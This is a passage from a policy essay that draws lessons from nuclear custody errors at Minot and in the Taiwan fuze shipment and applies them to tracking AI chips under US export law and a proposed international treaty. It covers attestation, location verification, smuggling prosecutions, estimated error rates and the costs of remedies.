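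### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting whoever sees a problem act on it, regardless of rank.

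In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where it could wreck an engine. The ship sent its airborne planes ashore until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day. At Minot, by contrast, when the bay chief reported that pylon G2203 was not ready, a colleague responded by looking at another schedule, and the tow went ahead.

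La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that his group had described how some organisations kept accidents rare, and had never claimed that good organisation could rule them out. This position is more modest than the one critics attacked, and it fits the evidence from Barksdale, where the handling crew did its check although it expected inert missiles. But aircraft carriers launch planes many times a day, so their crews see quickly when something goes wrong. A custody crew may go a whole career without finding a live warhead where an inert one should be, so it has much less chance to learn that its checks are worthwhile.

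### The last check

A more favourable reading of both events is that the system worked, though late. Staff at Barksdale found the warheads, Taiwan kept asking about its batteries, and no weapon or part is known to have reached anyone who meant harm.

This argument has some force for the warheads. A thief would have needed to know that they were on the bomber, and nobody did. An honest mix-up at two guarded bases is very different from a theft, and the Barksdale check shows the value of having one inspection at the receiving end, done by people who had no part in the sending.

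Its weakness is that the last check on the warheads came after the flight, too late to prevent the danger. In the Taiwan case, a foreign customer made the last check, so American procedures did not catch the error. If the depot had sent the fuzes to a unit that stored its battery shipments unopened, the error might have lasted much longer.

### What a shared cause does to four checks

Four independent checks that each miss one live warhead in a hundred let through only one in 100 million.

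Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from one cause that defeats all four checks at once, such as a schedule that lists a live pylon as inert. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining misses are still independent, and all four coincide with probability 0.009⁴, about one in 150 million, which is too small to matter. The chance that all four checks miss is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly 100,000 times higher than if all misses were independent.

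Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor, and a tenth is a common starting guess for sets of identical machines. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Arrangement | Live warheads that pass every check |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks, each missing 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four checks, a tenth of misses from a shared cause | 1 in 1,000 |
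| Eight checks, a tenth of misses from a shared cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four checks, each missing 0.5%, a tenth from a shared cause | 1 in 2,000 |
| Four checks, a hundredth of misses from a shared cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three checks with a shared cause (a tenth), plus one that it cannot affect | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding more checks of the same kind does not reduce the risk, and making each one twice as careful only halves it. Replacing one of the four checks with one that the shared cause does not affect cuts the risk a hundredfold. At Minot, the munitions controller could have provided such a check by using his tracking software, which kept a record of the warheads that did not depend on the uncorrected slides.

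A tenth is probably much too low for people who talk to each other and work from the same whiteboard. On G2203, four checks in a row failed before the fifth, at Barksdale, found the warheads. If each check fails 80 percent of the time once everyone believes the load is inert, all four fail 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The 80 percent is a poor estimate because it rests on one event, and it is biased upward because the public would probably never have heard of the error if Minot had caught it. But even at 50 percent, four checks would miss one in sixteen live pylons listed as inert. Safety would then depend mostly on how rarely anyone makes that listing error.

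### What two events can show about a rate

The Minot flight is strong evidence against the figure of one in 100 million. At that rate, even if 10,000 live pylons had been wrongly scheduled as inert, there would have been only about a one in 10,000 chance of any leaving undetected.

We can infer much less about the true rate from the two events. The rate is easier to estimate for the ferry flights. If they began in the spring of 2007 and kept to the planned pace of one every other week, about ten had taken place by 30 August. One failure in ten flights gives a 95 percent confidence interval from one in 400 to nearly one in two. This interval is too pessimistic, because the count stops at the flight that failed.

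The number of correct fuze shipments is unknown. But the depot misidentified a fifth forward section about a year after the first four, which suggests that the error was not very rare. Averaging the two cases also makes no sense, because a warhead with a correct serial-number record and a part in a mislabelled box face very different levels of risk.

A long period without a known failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a run of moves has no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about three divided by the number of moves. A thousand moves without an error would show only that the rate is below about one in 330. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such moves, and a move with an unnoticed error would be counted among them.

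Single checks are easier to measure because they fail more often. Evaluators could plant known errors, such as an inert pylon with the wrong number on its paperwork, and record whether crews catch them. If crews caught all of thirty planted errors, the miss rate would probably be below 10 percent. The test only works if crews aren't warned. Peyer's team found that units knew the date of a nuclear inspection as much as 18 months ahead and picked their best people for it, according to a written answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A test under those conditions measures how well the best crew performs when prepared, not how well a crew performs on a routine day like the one when G2203 was towed.

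## How AI chips are shipped and tracked today

An AI chip passes through more hands than the missiles at Minot did. Nearly everyone who handles it is a private company with its own records, and no public body keeps a list of every chip and who holds it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating such a registry.

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor first made for video games. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market, and the main US smuggling cases involve its chips.

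### From the factory to the scrapyard

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes NVIDIA's chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each with room for about sixty large processors, and tracks the wafers by batch. Some processors on a wafer usually fail, so nobody knows how many usable chips a batch contains until testing is finished. Packaging plants then join the working processors to memory. Each finished chip has a part number, which identifies the model as a stock number does, and its own serial number.

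Server makers such as Dell, Foxconn and Super Micro often put eight chips in a server. For NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, released in 2024, they also build racks of 72 chips. Once the chips are installed, shipping papers usually list the number of servers, racks or pallets, and the server maker keeps the chips' serial numbers in a parts list. The table describes common commercial practice, which differs between firms.

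| Stage | What people count | Number they record | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory to packaging plant | Wafers, then working processors | Batch and wafer numbers | Factory and packaging plant |
| Packaging plant to server maker | Chips, or boards carrying several | Part and serial numbers | Chip designer and server maker |
| Server maker to distributor or customer | Servers or racks | The server's serial number | Server maker, distributor |
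| Freight | Boxes or pallets, by weight | Waybill number | Carrier |
| Customs | Quantity and value | Tariff and export-control codes | Exporter and government |
| Data centre | Servers, and chips once they are running | Asset tag, serial number, rack position | Operator |
| Repair | The faulty chip, board or server | Return number, old and new serial numbers | Operator and manufacturer |
| Resale or scrap | Servers, or weight of scrap | Sometimes only an invoice | Buyer and seller |

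A carrier can see when one pallet out of twenty is missing. But if a server leaves the factory with seven chips instead of eight, the freight papers will be correct at every handover, and nobody will notice the mistake until someone starts the server. A closed server also has nothing like the missile's observation window. A server model with restricted chips can look the same from outside as one with cheaper chips.

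"GPU" is an unreliable unit for counting chips. A Blackwell chip contains two processors in one package. In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had been wrong to call this one GPU, and that a next-generation rack of 72 packages would count as 144 GPUs. But when NVIDIA launched that rack in January 2026, the name included the number 72 instead. An inspector who checked a declaration of 144 GPUs by counting packages would find only 72, even if none were missing.

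### How many chips there are

Epoch AI, a research group that compiles chip sales, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip from 2022 that researchers use to compare computing power. Epoch found that the total was doubling about every seven months.

If the stock kept doubling every seven months, it would be equivalent to about 45 million H100s in early December 2026 (15 × 2^(11/7)). A doubling time of six months gives 53 million, and eight months gives 39 million. The number of physical chips is lower, because a Blackwell does the work of more than two H100s, but it is probably in the tens of millions.

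The estimate is based largely on company revenues, prices and analysts' reports rather than a count of chips. Because it relies on sales, it also includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped. A five percent error would amount to more than two million H100-equivalents, so the estimate can show how the stock is growing but could not reveal a missing shipment.

### US law in December 2026

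US export law covers most advanced AI chips wherever they are made, because their designers or manufacturers depend on American technology. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send or re-export chips above certain performance limits to China and some other countries. The exporter declares the buyer, the final recipient, the quantity, the value and the control category, and must keep its records for five years. The declaration generally has no field for each chip's serial number.

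In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Estimates of China's chip stock based on licences would therefore have been far too high.

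Whether a licence is required can also depend on who uses a chip, even if the chip doesn't move. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Serial numbers and locations don't help enforce that part of the rule, because neither changes when a new customer starts using the chips.

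Commerce officials can do an end-use check, visiting a buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. NVIDIA also does its own checks at customer sites. These checks are the closest equivalent in the chip trade to the Barksdale crew's look through the window, but they cover only the sites that officials or NVIDIA choose to visit.

As of early December 2026, no general US law required AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would change this. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

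The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, such as location signals from the chip or site visits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes two weak passages from the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. One refers to "periodic" audits, which would let operators know roughly when to expect an inspector, much as Air Force units knew the dates of nuclear inspections. The other gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. The quoted text applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so on a plain reading it would not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

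Industry and its critics dispute whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nobody put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions. Both positions could be right if the staff meant finding the approximate location of a running chip and the association was worried about tracking every chip reliably.

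Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, relies on whistleblowers instead of the chips themselves. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The bill had passed the Senate but not the House when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* appeared.

### What a running chip can prove

NVIDIA offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips for faults and can also confirm their identity through attestation, a cryptographic exchange in which a powered-on chip proves what it is. According to NVIDIA, the operator installs a small program on each server to collect measurements of the chip's configuration. The chip signs these measurements with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the operator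 asks.

A signature is much better evidence of identity than a sticker, because nobody can peel it off and put it on another box. But the signature works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation.

NVIDIA estimates a chip's location from the time messages take to travel between the chip and the company's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most one millisecond, the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment and indirect cables make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near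 a given server, while a slow reply proves very little.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites from another outlet. This may be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. It would not reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city about 15 miles away that also has many data centres, and it cannot separate two buildings on the same estate.

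The proof also depends on the chip's secret key staying inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from somewhere else. An ordinary smuggler probably couldn't extract a key, but a government might be able to. Governments of countries that import the chips also have reason to distrust the mechanism. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible tracking functions and "backdoors" in its chips, and NVIDIA denied that the chips had them.

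The service cannot locate a chip that is switched off. If a server spends three weeks in a crate at sea, it will miss 21 daily checks, and the missed checks will look the same whether the ship is heading for the declared port or another one. After arrival, the operator may leave the server in storage for months while waiting for electricity. The last successful check shows only where the chip was that day. A chip can also miss checks because it broke, the network failed or someone removed the program.

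Missing checks are visible for chips that an operator has enrolled. NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* and *Inventory* describe a system in which operators add servers themselves, and the display covers only those servers. If an operator receives 1,000 servers and enrols 900, all 900 can pass their checks every day. Someone would have to compare the display with the seller's delivery records to discover the other 100.

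On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips as their main business, to use the Fleet Intelligence service. It did not give a start date or list the chips that the requirement applies to. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

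In October 2025 Huang said that NVIDIA had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in a year. Even if he counted each package as two GPUs, that is three million packages, and NVIDIA has sold many more since, on top of millions of older chips. Fleet Intelligence therefore probably covers less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre chips. The new requirement will raise that share, but it does not affect the American companies that are the largest owners of AI chips.

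### Diversion cases

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, and that it had charged two other men in the same investigation. It said the businessman and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips.

According to prosecutors, intermediaries bought chips by claiming the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company, and the shipping papers described the contents as ordinary computer parts. The fuzes sent to Taiwan were also misidentified, but by accident.

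The announcement left out what first alerted investigators. Prosecutors accuse one of the men of helping to invent a story to get detained equipment released, which means investigators had stopped at least some goods before making the arrests.

In a larger case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI technology to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge.

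The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use, and that many of them were then sent to China in unmarked boxes. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers and moved labels from the real ones onto them. Prosecutors say the replicas also deceived a Commerce Department official. The announcement gives only the government's side, and does not prove these allegations.

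If the allegations are true, the visitors went to the right place, saw about the right number of servers and could have read the right serial numbers. Gates ordered the same kind of physical count in 2008. It works well for finding honest mistakes because nobody is trying to make the numbers match. To catch a deliberate swap, an inspector has to read the serial number from inside a running machine.

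An inspector can check a warehouse for replica servers by switching on a random sample, which need not take long. If half the servers were replicas, switching on five would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of exposing at least one. If only one in a hundred were a replica, the inspector would have to switch on about 300 for similar confidence. The inspector has to choose the servers, because an owner hiding replicas would choose working ones, and the warehouse needs enough power to run them.

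A third case, from November 2025, involved shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. Asianet Newsable, citing a congressional committee, describes the accused as three Chinese nationals, but the Justice Department named four people, two of them US citizens. Prosecutors said the group used a Florida company that claimed to deal in real estate, and that 400 A100 chips reached China in two shipments before authorities stopped two more. The A100, H100 and H200, the models in the Texas and Florida cases, do not support Fleet Intelligence's attestation, so requiring the service would not have given investigators a signed identity for any of those chips.

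Some diversions begin before a chip has a serial number. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC had apparently made the processor for another Chinese customer, which it then stopped supplying. TSMC could have counted its production accurately without detecting the diversion, because the false entry was the customer's name. As with the forward sections in Tainan, someone discovered the problem by opening the finished product.

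Prosecuted cases probably account for only a small part of the smuggling. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would be about 5,300 chips. The range is wide because smuggled chips leave false records, so researchers have to rely on press reports, resale listings and the known use of chips in China.

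A suspected diversion can take a long time to resolve. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and large NVIDIA customer, before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added the company to its list of restricted firms on 23 November 2026.

### Honest errors

Much less is on record about chips lost or misdirected by accident. Chip and server makers do not publish counts of misdirected shipments or lost returns, and a missing crate of servers would probably be handled as an insurance claim. A firm that sends a server to the wrong data centre and gets it back generally has no duty to report it, unless the server crossed a border without a required licence. The Commerce Department encourages exporters to report their own violations but does not publish most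 of those reports.

Data centres also lose track of whether their machines are being used. Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor examined about 4,000 ordinary servers in 2015 and found that 30 percent were switched on but had done no useful work for at least six months. The owners may still have been able to find these servers, and someone would probably notice an idle AI chip sooner because it is so expensive.

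Repairs are probably the best place to look for honest errors in tracking AI chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day, or 9,000 a year. A restart fixes many of them. If one in ten led to a replacement, the site would swap about 900 chips a year. For each swap, staff would have to remove one serial number from the inventory, add another and track the faulty part until the repairer confirmed its arrival.

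Suppose staff forget to update the inventory after one swap in fifty. After a year, a serial-number count would show 18 missing chips and 18 unknown ones. Matching repair papers could explain them all. Without the papers, an inspector could not tell these swaps from thefts in which someone replaced the stolen chip with another.

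## Which errors would recur in moving AI chips to monitored sites

A data centre that finds 18 unexplained serial numbers can usually resolve the discrepancy with its suppliers. Under an international agreement, another government would also want to know where the chips went, and it might not believe the explanation.

### What a treaty would ask of each shipment

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a new technical body would track AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist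 yet.

The draft covers every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, list them and gather them in sites it has declared to the technical body. The list must give the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers "where available". Each country must update it at least every 90 days.

Before moving any chips, a country must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chips cross a border, both countries coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, which may also demand chain-of-custody records. In an emergency, a country may move chips first and report as soon as it can. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

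These terms are stricter than those for the forward sections that F.E. Warren sent to Hill in 2005, but they make custody records optional, and the phrase "where available" lets a country leave out serial numbers. They also require coordination of custody without specifying who is responsible for a crate in transit.

Many chips would not have to move. Scher and colleagues would let sites with more computing power than 10,000 H100s become monitored sites where they stand, if the owners can secure them. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into larger sites. The treaty text allows 120 days for everything, but in an appendix they expect that registering the smallest clusters will take until the second year. The appendix's timetable is probably more realistic.

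Other proposals cover parts of the system. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give each chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory and record its owner, transfers and declared use in a central database. Scher and Thiergart would use declarations and inspections to establish once where the chips are, then cameras or on-chip mechanisms to show that they stay there. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments identify existing stockpiles and restrict how many chips are sold directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres, which would also reduce the number of shipments.

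### How chips differ from warheads

The Air Force planned one missile ferry flight every other week. Moving millions of servers in a few months would involve thousands of loads a day. Most of the people handling them would work for freight companies and data centres, without nuclear-style certification, and many would be new to the job.

A lost chip also does not hurt anyone directly, which makes an accident less serious but removes the fear that makes people careful around warheads. Price partly makes up for this. At about $30,000 per chip, the chips in an eight-chip server cost about $240,000, so the owner has a good reason to keep track of them. By contrast, nobody at F.E. Warren missed the four forward sections, because the base had sent them back as excess.

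This motive could disappear once a treaty is in force. Under the draft, owners must switch off chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. An owner who is no longer allowed to run a server has much less reason to notice that it is missing, and a government that has promised compensation may care more about the total it owes than about each server.

The parties would also distrust each other, which was not the case at Minot and Barksdale. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. This distrust could improve checks, since a suspicious recipient would open the boxes, but it also means that the other side may take an honest mistake for cheating.

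### Errors that would probably recur

Of the nine kinds of error in the two nuclear cases, five would probably recur in much the same form.

**A change of plan doesn't reach the working documents.** Suppose the technical body approves a transfer of 40 racks to one site, and ten days later the power company tells that site its connection will be late. The planners switch to another site, but the carrier has already printed the manifest, so the drivers take the racks to the first site, where a guard signs for them. The 14-day notice makes this error more likely, because plans often change within two weeks. If each change restarted the notice period, planners would also be tempted to arrange changes by telephone.

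Some of the goods that reached Taiwan on an American arms flight in 2025 were not on the manifest, according to the DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of the DoW's Tracking and Accountability of Presidential Drawdown Equipment* (2026). A month before the flight, Air Force officials decided to load everything at one airfield in Texas instead of two, which saved about $100,000. Officials later said that nobody had clear guidance for using that airfield and that staff had skipped mandatory steps because of the rapid pace. A 120-day deadline for moving a whole country's chips would create much more time pressure than this flight did.

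**People trust the label without checking the contents.** If a technician removes a tray with four chips from a 72-chip rack for repair, and a crew seals and ships the rack the next day, the label still lists 72 chips and the receiving clerk enters 72. The depot at Hill made the same mistake. It is very likely to recur with AI chips, because opening a sealed rack is slow and the clerk has no tool for counting chips from the outside.

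**Look-alike items are stored together.** If a warehouse holds two pallets of the same server model, one with H100s and the other with cheaper chips, a forklift driver could take the wrong one. Scher and colleagues want countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other hardware, much as the Air Force separated live and inert missiles in 2008. But they add that this is not strictly necessary and that AI chips often share a site with other chips today. Countries would probably drop the rule the first time it proved expensive to follow.

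**Special controls merge into general ones.** After a few years, an operator with thousands of old H100s might ask to track them in its ordinary asset database, because nobody trains leading models on them any more. The warehouse contractor at Hill had a similar exemption for obsolete stock. But old chips can still matter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that new methods let a training run combine different kinds of hardware, so someone could add old unregistered chips to new registered ones and exceed a legal limit unnoticed.

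**Nobody is in overall charge.** Suppose a pallet of servers spends a weekend in a customs warehouse at an airport. The sender has a collection receipt, the recipient has signed nothing, and the carrier's contract covers only the value of the goods. If a server disappears, the owner, two carriers, two governments and the technical body can each blame someone else. Either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions, so a dispute over responsibility might never be settled. The approval for each transfer could prevent this by naming one custodian for every leg of the journey.

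### Errors that would change form, or fade

**People skip checks because they believe the load is harmless.** Crews at Minot had to judge whether a missile was nuclear, and chip handlers would have to judge whether a shipment is covered by the rules. The draft removes one excuse for skipping checks by treating broken chips the same as working ones. But it creates another, because the notice rule has no minimum shipment size. Read literally, the rule requires 14 days' notice and an approval before a technician can send one faulty chip for repair.

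There would be many such repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is rough. For 16 million chips, it would mean about 72,000 replacements a year. If each one meant shipping one chip out and another in, the technical body would have to approve nearly 400 repair shipments a day. People would probably start to treat repairs as exempt from checks long before anyone changed the rule, as happened with ferry flights at Minot.

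**Nobody acts on an alarm.** Taiwan's complaint stalled partly because officials thought it was about batteries. With chips, the problem would be the number of alarms. At the fault rate Meta saw on its 16,384 H100s, 16 million chips would have about 4,000 faults a day. Many would clear after a restart, but until then remote monitoring couldn't distinguish a faulty chip from a stolen one, because neither would respond.

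**An inventory that only reads labels cannot detect a swap.** Suppose a server maker repairs a board by fitting a new chip and returns it under the board's old number. The sticker would still match the records, but querying the running machine would reveal an unknown chip and a missing one. Unlike in the Taiwan case, a better count would detect the swap, but it would also turn a routine repair into a discrepancy that someone has to explain.

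**An address is out of date.** This is the one kind of error that would probably become rarer. Each transfer would have its own approved destination, and the receiving site would be expecting the load, so the site would soon notice if a wrong address kept it from arriving. The error could still happen with repairs, for example if an operator uses pre-printed return labels for a service centre that has closed.

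### Would chips that identify themselves solve this?

A fair objection is that all these errors come from identifying goods by their labels, while attestation can verify a modern chip's identity directly. If the four fuze assemblies had had this feature, the depot would not have shelved them as batteries. The technology is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware for checking chip locations remotely, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that measure response delays. They rate the method highly effective, and a rough prototype has worked on H100s.

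The objection is right about chips already running at their destination. A signed reply does not depend on a sticker, a manifest or a tired clerk, so a shared false belief cannot defeat it. It could also reveal errors sooner. The Taiwan mistake lasted three years, while a mislabelled server would go unnoticed for about a week if the new site switched it on within that time.

It helps much less before then, because a chip in a crate or warehouse has no power and cannot respond. Consolidating chips in a hurry would probably lengthen this period, because they would arrive faster than sites could connect them to power. Scher and colleagues expect that some sites would first have to build more capacity.

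Attestation also cannot reveal an unlisted chip, and owners of existing chips could decline the firmware update, as Scher and colleagues point out.

*The Closing Window* proposes a stronger version, in which new chips work only while they can prove their location. A chip lost in transit would then be useless to whoever had it, which matters more than knowing where it is. This would be an improvement, but only for future chips, and a network failure could shut down a compliant data centre. The mechanism would also have to withstand governments that can afford to take chips apart and extract their keys.

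Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that mechanisms like these do not need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors use. That seems a sensible goal for custody too, since a recipient who finds a broken seal knows which crate to open first. But this again requires sending an inspector to look at the seal.

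### Eight million handovers

Suppose 2 million servers with eight chips each have to move, or 16 million chips in total. This is a high figure if the largest sites stay where they are. Each server passes from the old site to a carrier, a freight hub, a second carrier, and then the new site. At four handovers per server, the move involves 8 million handovers.

The warehouse contractor at Hill advertised one classified shipping error per 180,000 issues. Correcting for errors that recipients did not report raises the rate to about one in 70,000. Over 8 million handovers, the two rates would produce about 44 and 114 errors. These estimates depend heavily on how many of the depot's 180,000 issues were classified.

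| Share of the 180,000 issues that were classified | Errors in 8 million handovers, if recipients reported every error | Errors if they reported 39 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 114 |
| One in ten | 444 | 1,140 |
| One in a hundred | 4,440 | 11,400 |

The rates may not carry over to servers, because issuing an item from a warehouse involves finding it on a shelf, packing it and addressing it, while most server handovers involve only a signature next to a truck. If only one of the four handovers carries a comparable risk, the estimates in the first row drop to about 11 and 28 errors.

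But the depot's figure also leaves out receiving errors, and the consolidation would include 2 million arrivals at sites whose staff have never done this work. Receiving could well cause most of the errors.

The estimate also treats errors as separate events, although they often come in batches. A server maker with the wrong part number on one label template could mislabel 500 servers in an afternoon. The actual number of errors might therefore stay close to zero for weeks and then jump by several hundred.

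Commercial handlers may make fewer errors than the depot, because they scan barcodes at every step and their customers complain quickly about missing goods. But they would be moving heavy, fragile racks in a rush, so they may make more. Without published error rates for server shipments, it is hard to say which is more likely.

Even 114 lost servers would hold only 912 chips, or about one in 17,500 of those that moved. But each loss could be legally serious, because a server that ended up in the wrong warehouse could be an undeclared cluster. A Blackwell chip does the work of more than two H100s, so a single server with eight of them exceeds the draft's limit of 16 H100s.

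### How honest errors can hide theft or look like it

If everyone knew that honest mistakes would misplace about 114 servers on average, chance alone would still typically make the actual number vary by about 11 either way (the square root of 114). A total of 134 would not look very unusual, so a government could take 20 servers and the loss could pass as bad luck.

Twenty H100 servers contain 160 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, that 100 H100s would need about 117 days to complete the largest training run their treaty allows. With 160 chips it would take about 73 days, less than the 90 days between updates of a country's register.

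In reality nobody would know the honest error rate, so it would be much easier to hide a theft. The difference between 44 and 114 errors is 70 servers, or 560 chips, which together could reach the limit in about three weeks. But the chips would have to be in one place or well connected, and honest mistakes leave servers scattered across many warehouses. The missing servers' last known locations may therefore be better evidence of theft than their number.

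The same uncertainty can produce false accusations. Inspectors who trusted the advertised rate would expect about 44 errors, give or take seven. If they found 114 only because the advertised rate was too low, it would still seem almost certain that someone had taken about 70 servers, because chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation.

The accused country might be unable to clear itself, because its best defence is a complete set of records and honest mistakes are often mistakes in those records. China's foreign ministry publicly complained about the fuze shipment even though the United States had announced the mistake itself. The reaction would probably be much sharper if a rival's inspectors found the error first.

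Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty. They compare the amount of material listed in a plant's records with the amount they measure, and test whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. This should be easier for chips, which can be counted exactly, so the difference ought to be zero. In practice the errors are in the records, and nobody has measured how large they are.

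### Remedies, and what each would cost

The cheapest remedy is to move fewer chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre on site, so none are lost in transit. But the chips then stay with owners who might want to hide some of them, so the site needs good locks and cameras.

**Opening and testing on receipt.** The receiving site would switch on every server and record the numbers read from the running chips. If this takes two technicians an hour per server, checking 2 million servers would take 4 million hours of work, or about 4,200 technicians working for 120 days. At $50 an hour, the labor would cost $200 million, or $100 per server, each worth about $240,000.

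Electricity would not be a serious obstacle to testing. The sites would have to test about 16,700 servers a day. If each test bench handled ten a day, they would need about 1,700 benches, whose H100s would draw around 9 megawatts in total. Liquid-cooled racks would be harder to test, because the site has to connect their cooling before switching them on.

Testing a sample would be cheaper but would not reliably find rare errors. If 114 of the 2 million servers were wrong, a random test of 10,000 would have only about a 44 percent chance of finding one of them. Sampling is good at exposing large-scale cheating, such as a warehouse full of replicas.

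Testing on receipt also comes late, as the check at Barksdale did, so the sender should run the same test on the day of departure. If a chip responds to the test at the old site on Monday but not at the new one on Friday, the search can start with the people who had it in between.

The sender and the recipient would both sign a list of the chips' serial numbers. Carriers cannot see inside the crates, so their signatures on that list would prove little. They would sign for each crate's seal number instead.

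People can also sign falsely. Avellar and Grunewald report that, in the Super Micro case, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that a company name its representatives in advance and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival. This would cost little, but it would make last-minute staff changes a nuisance at thousands of sites.

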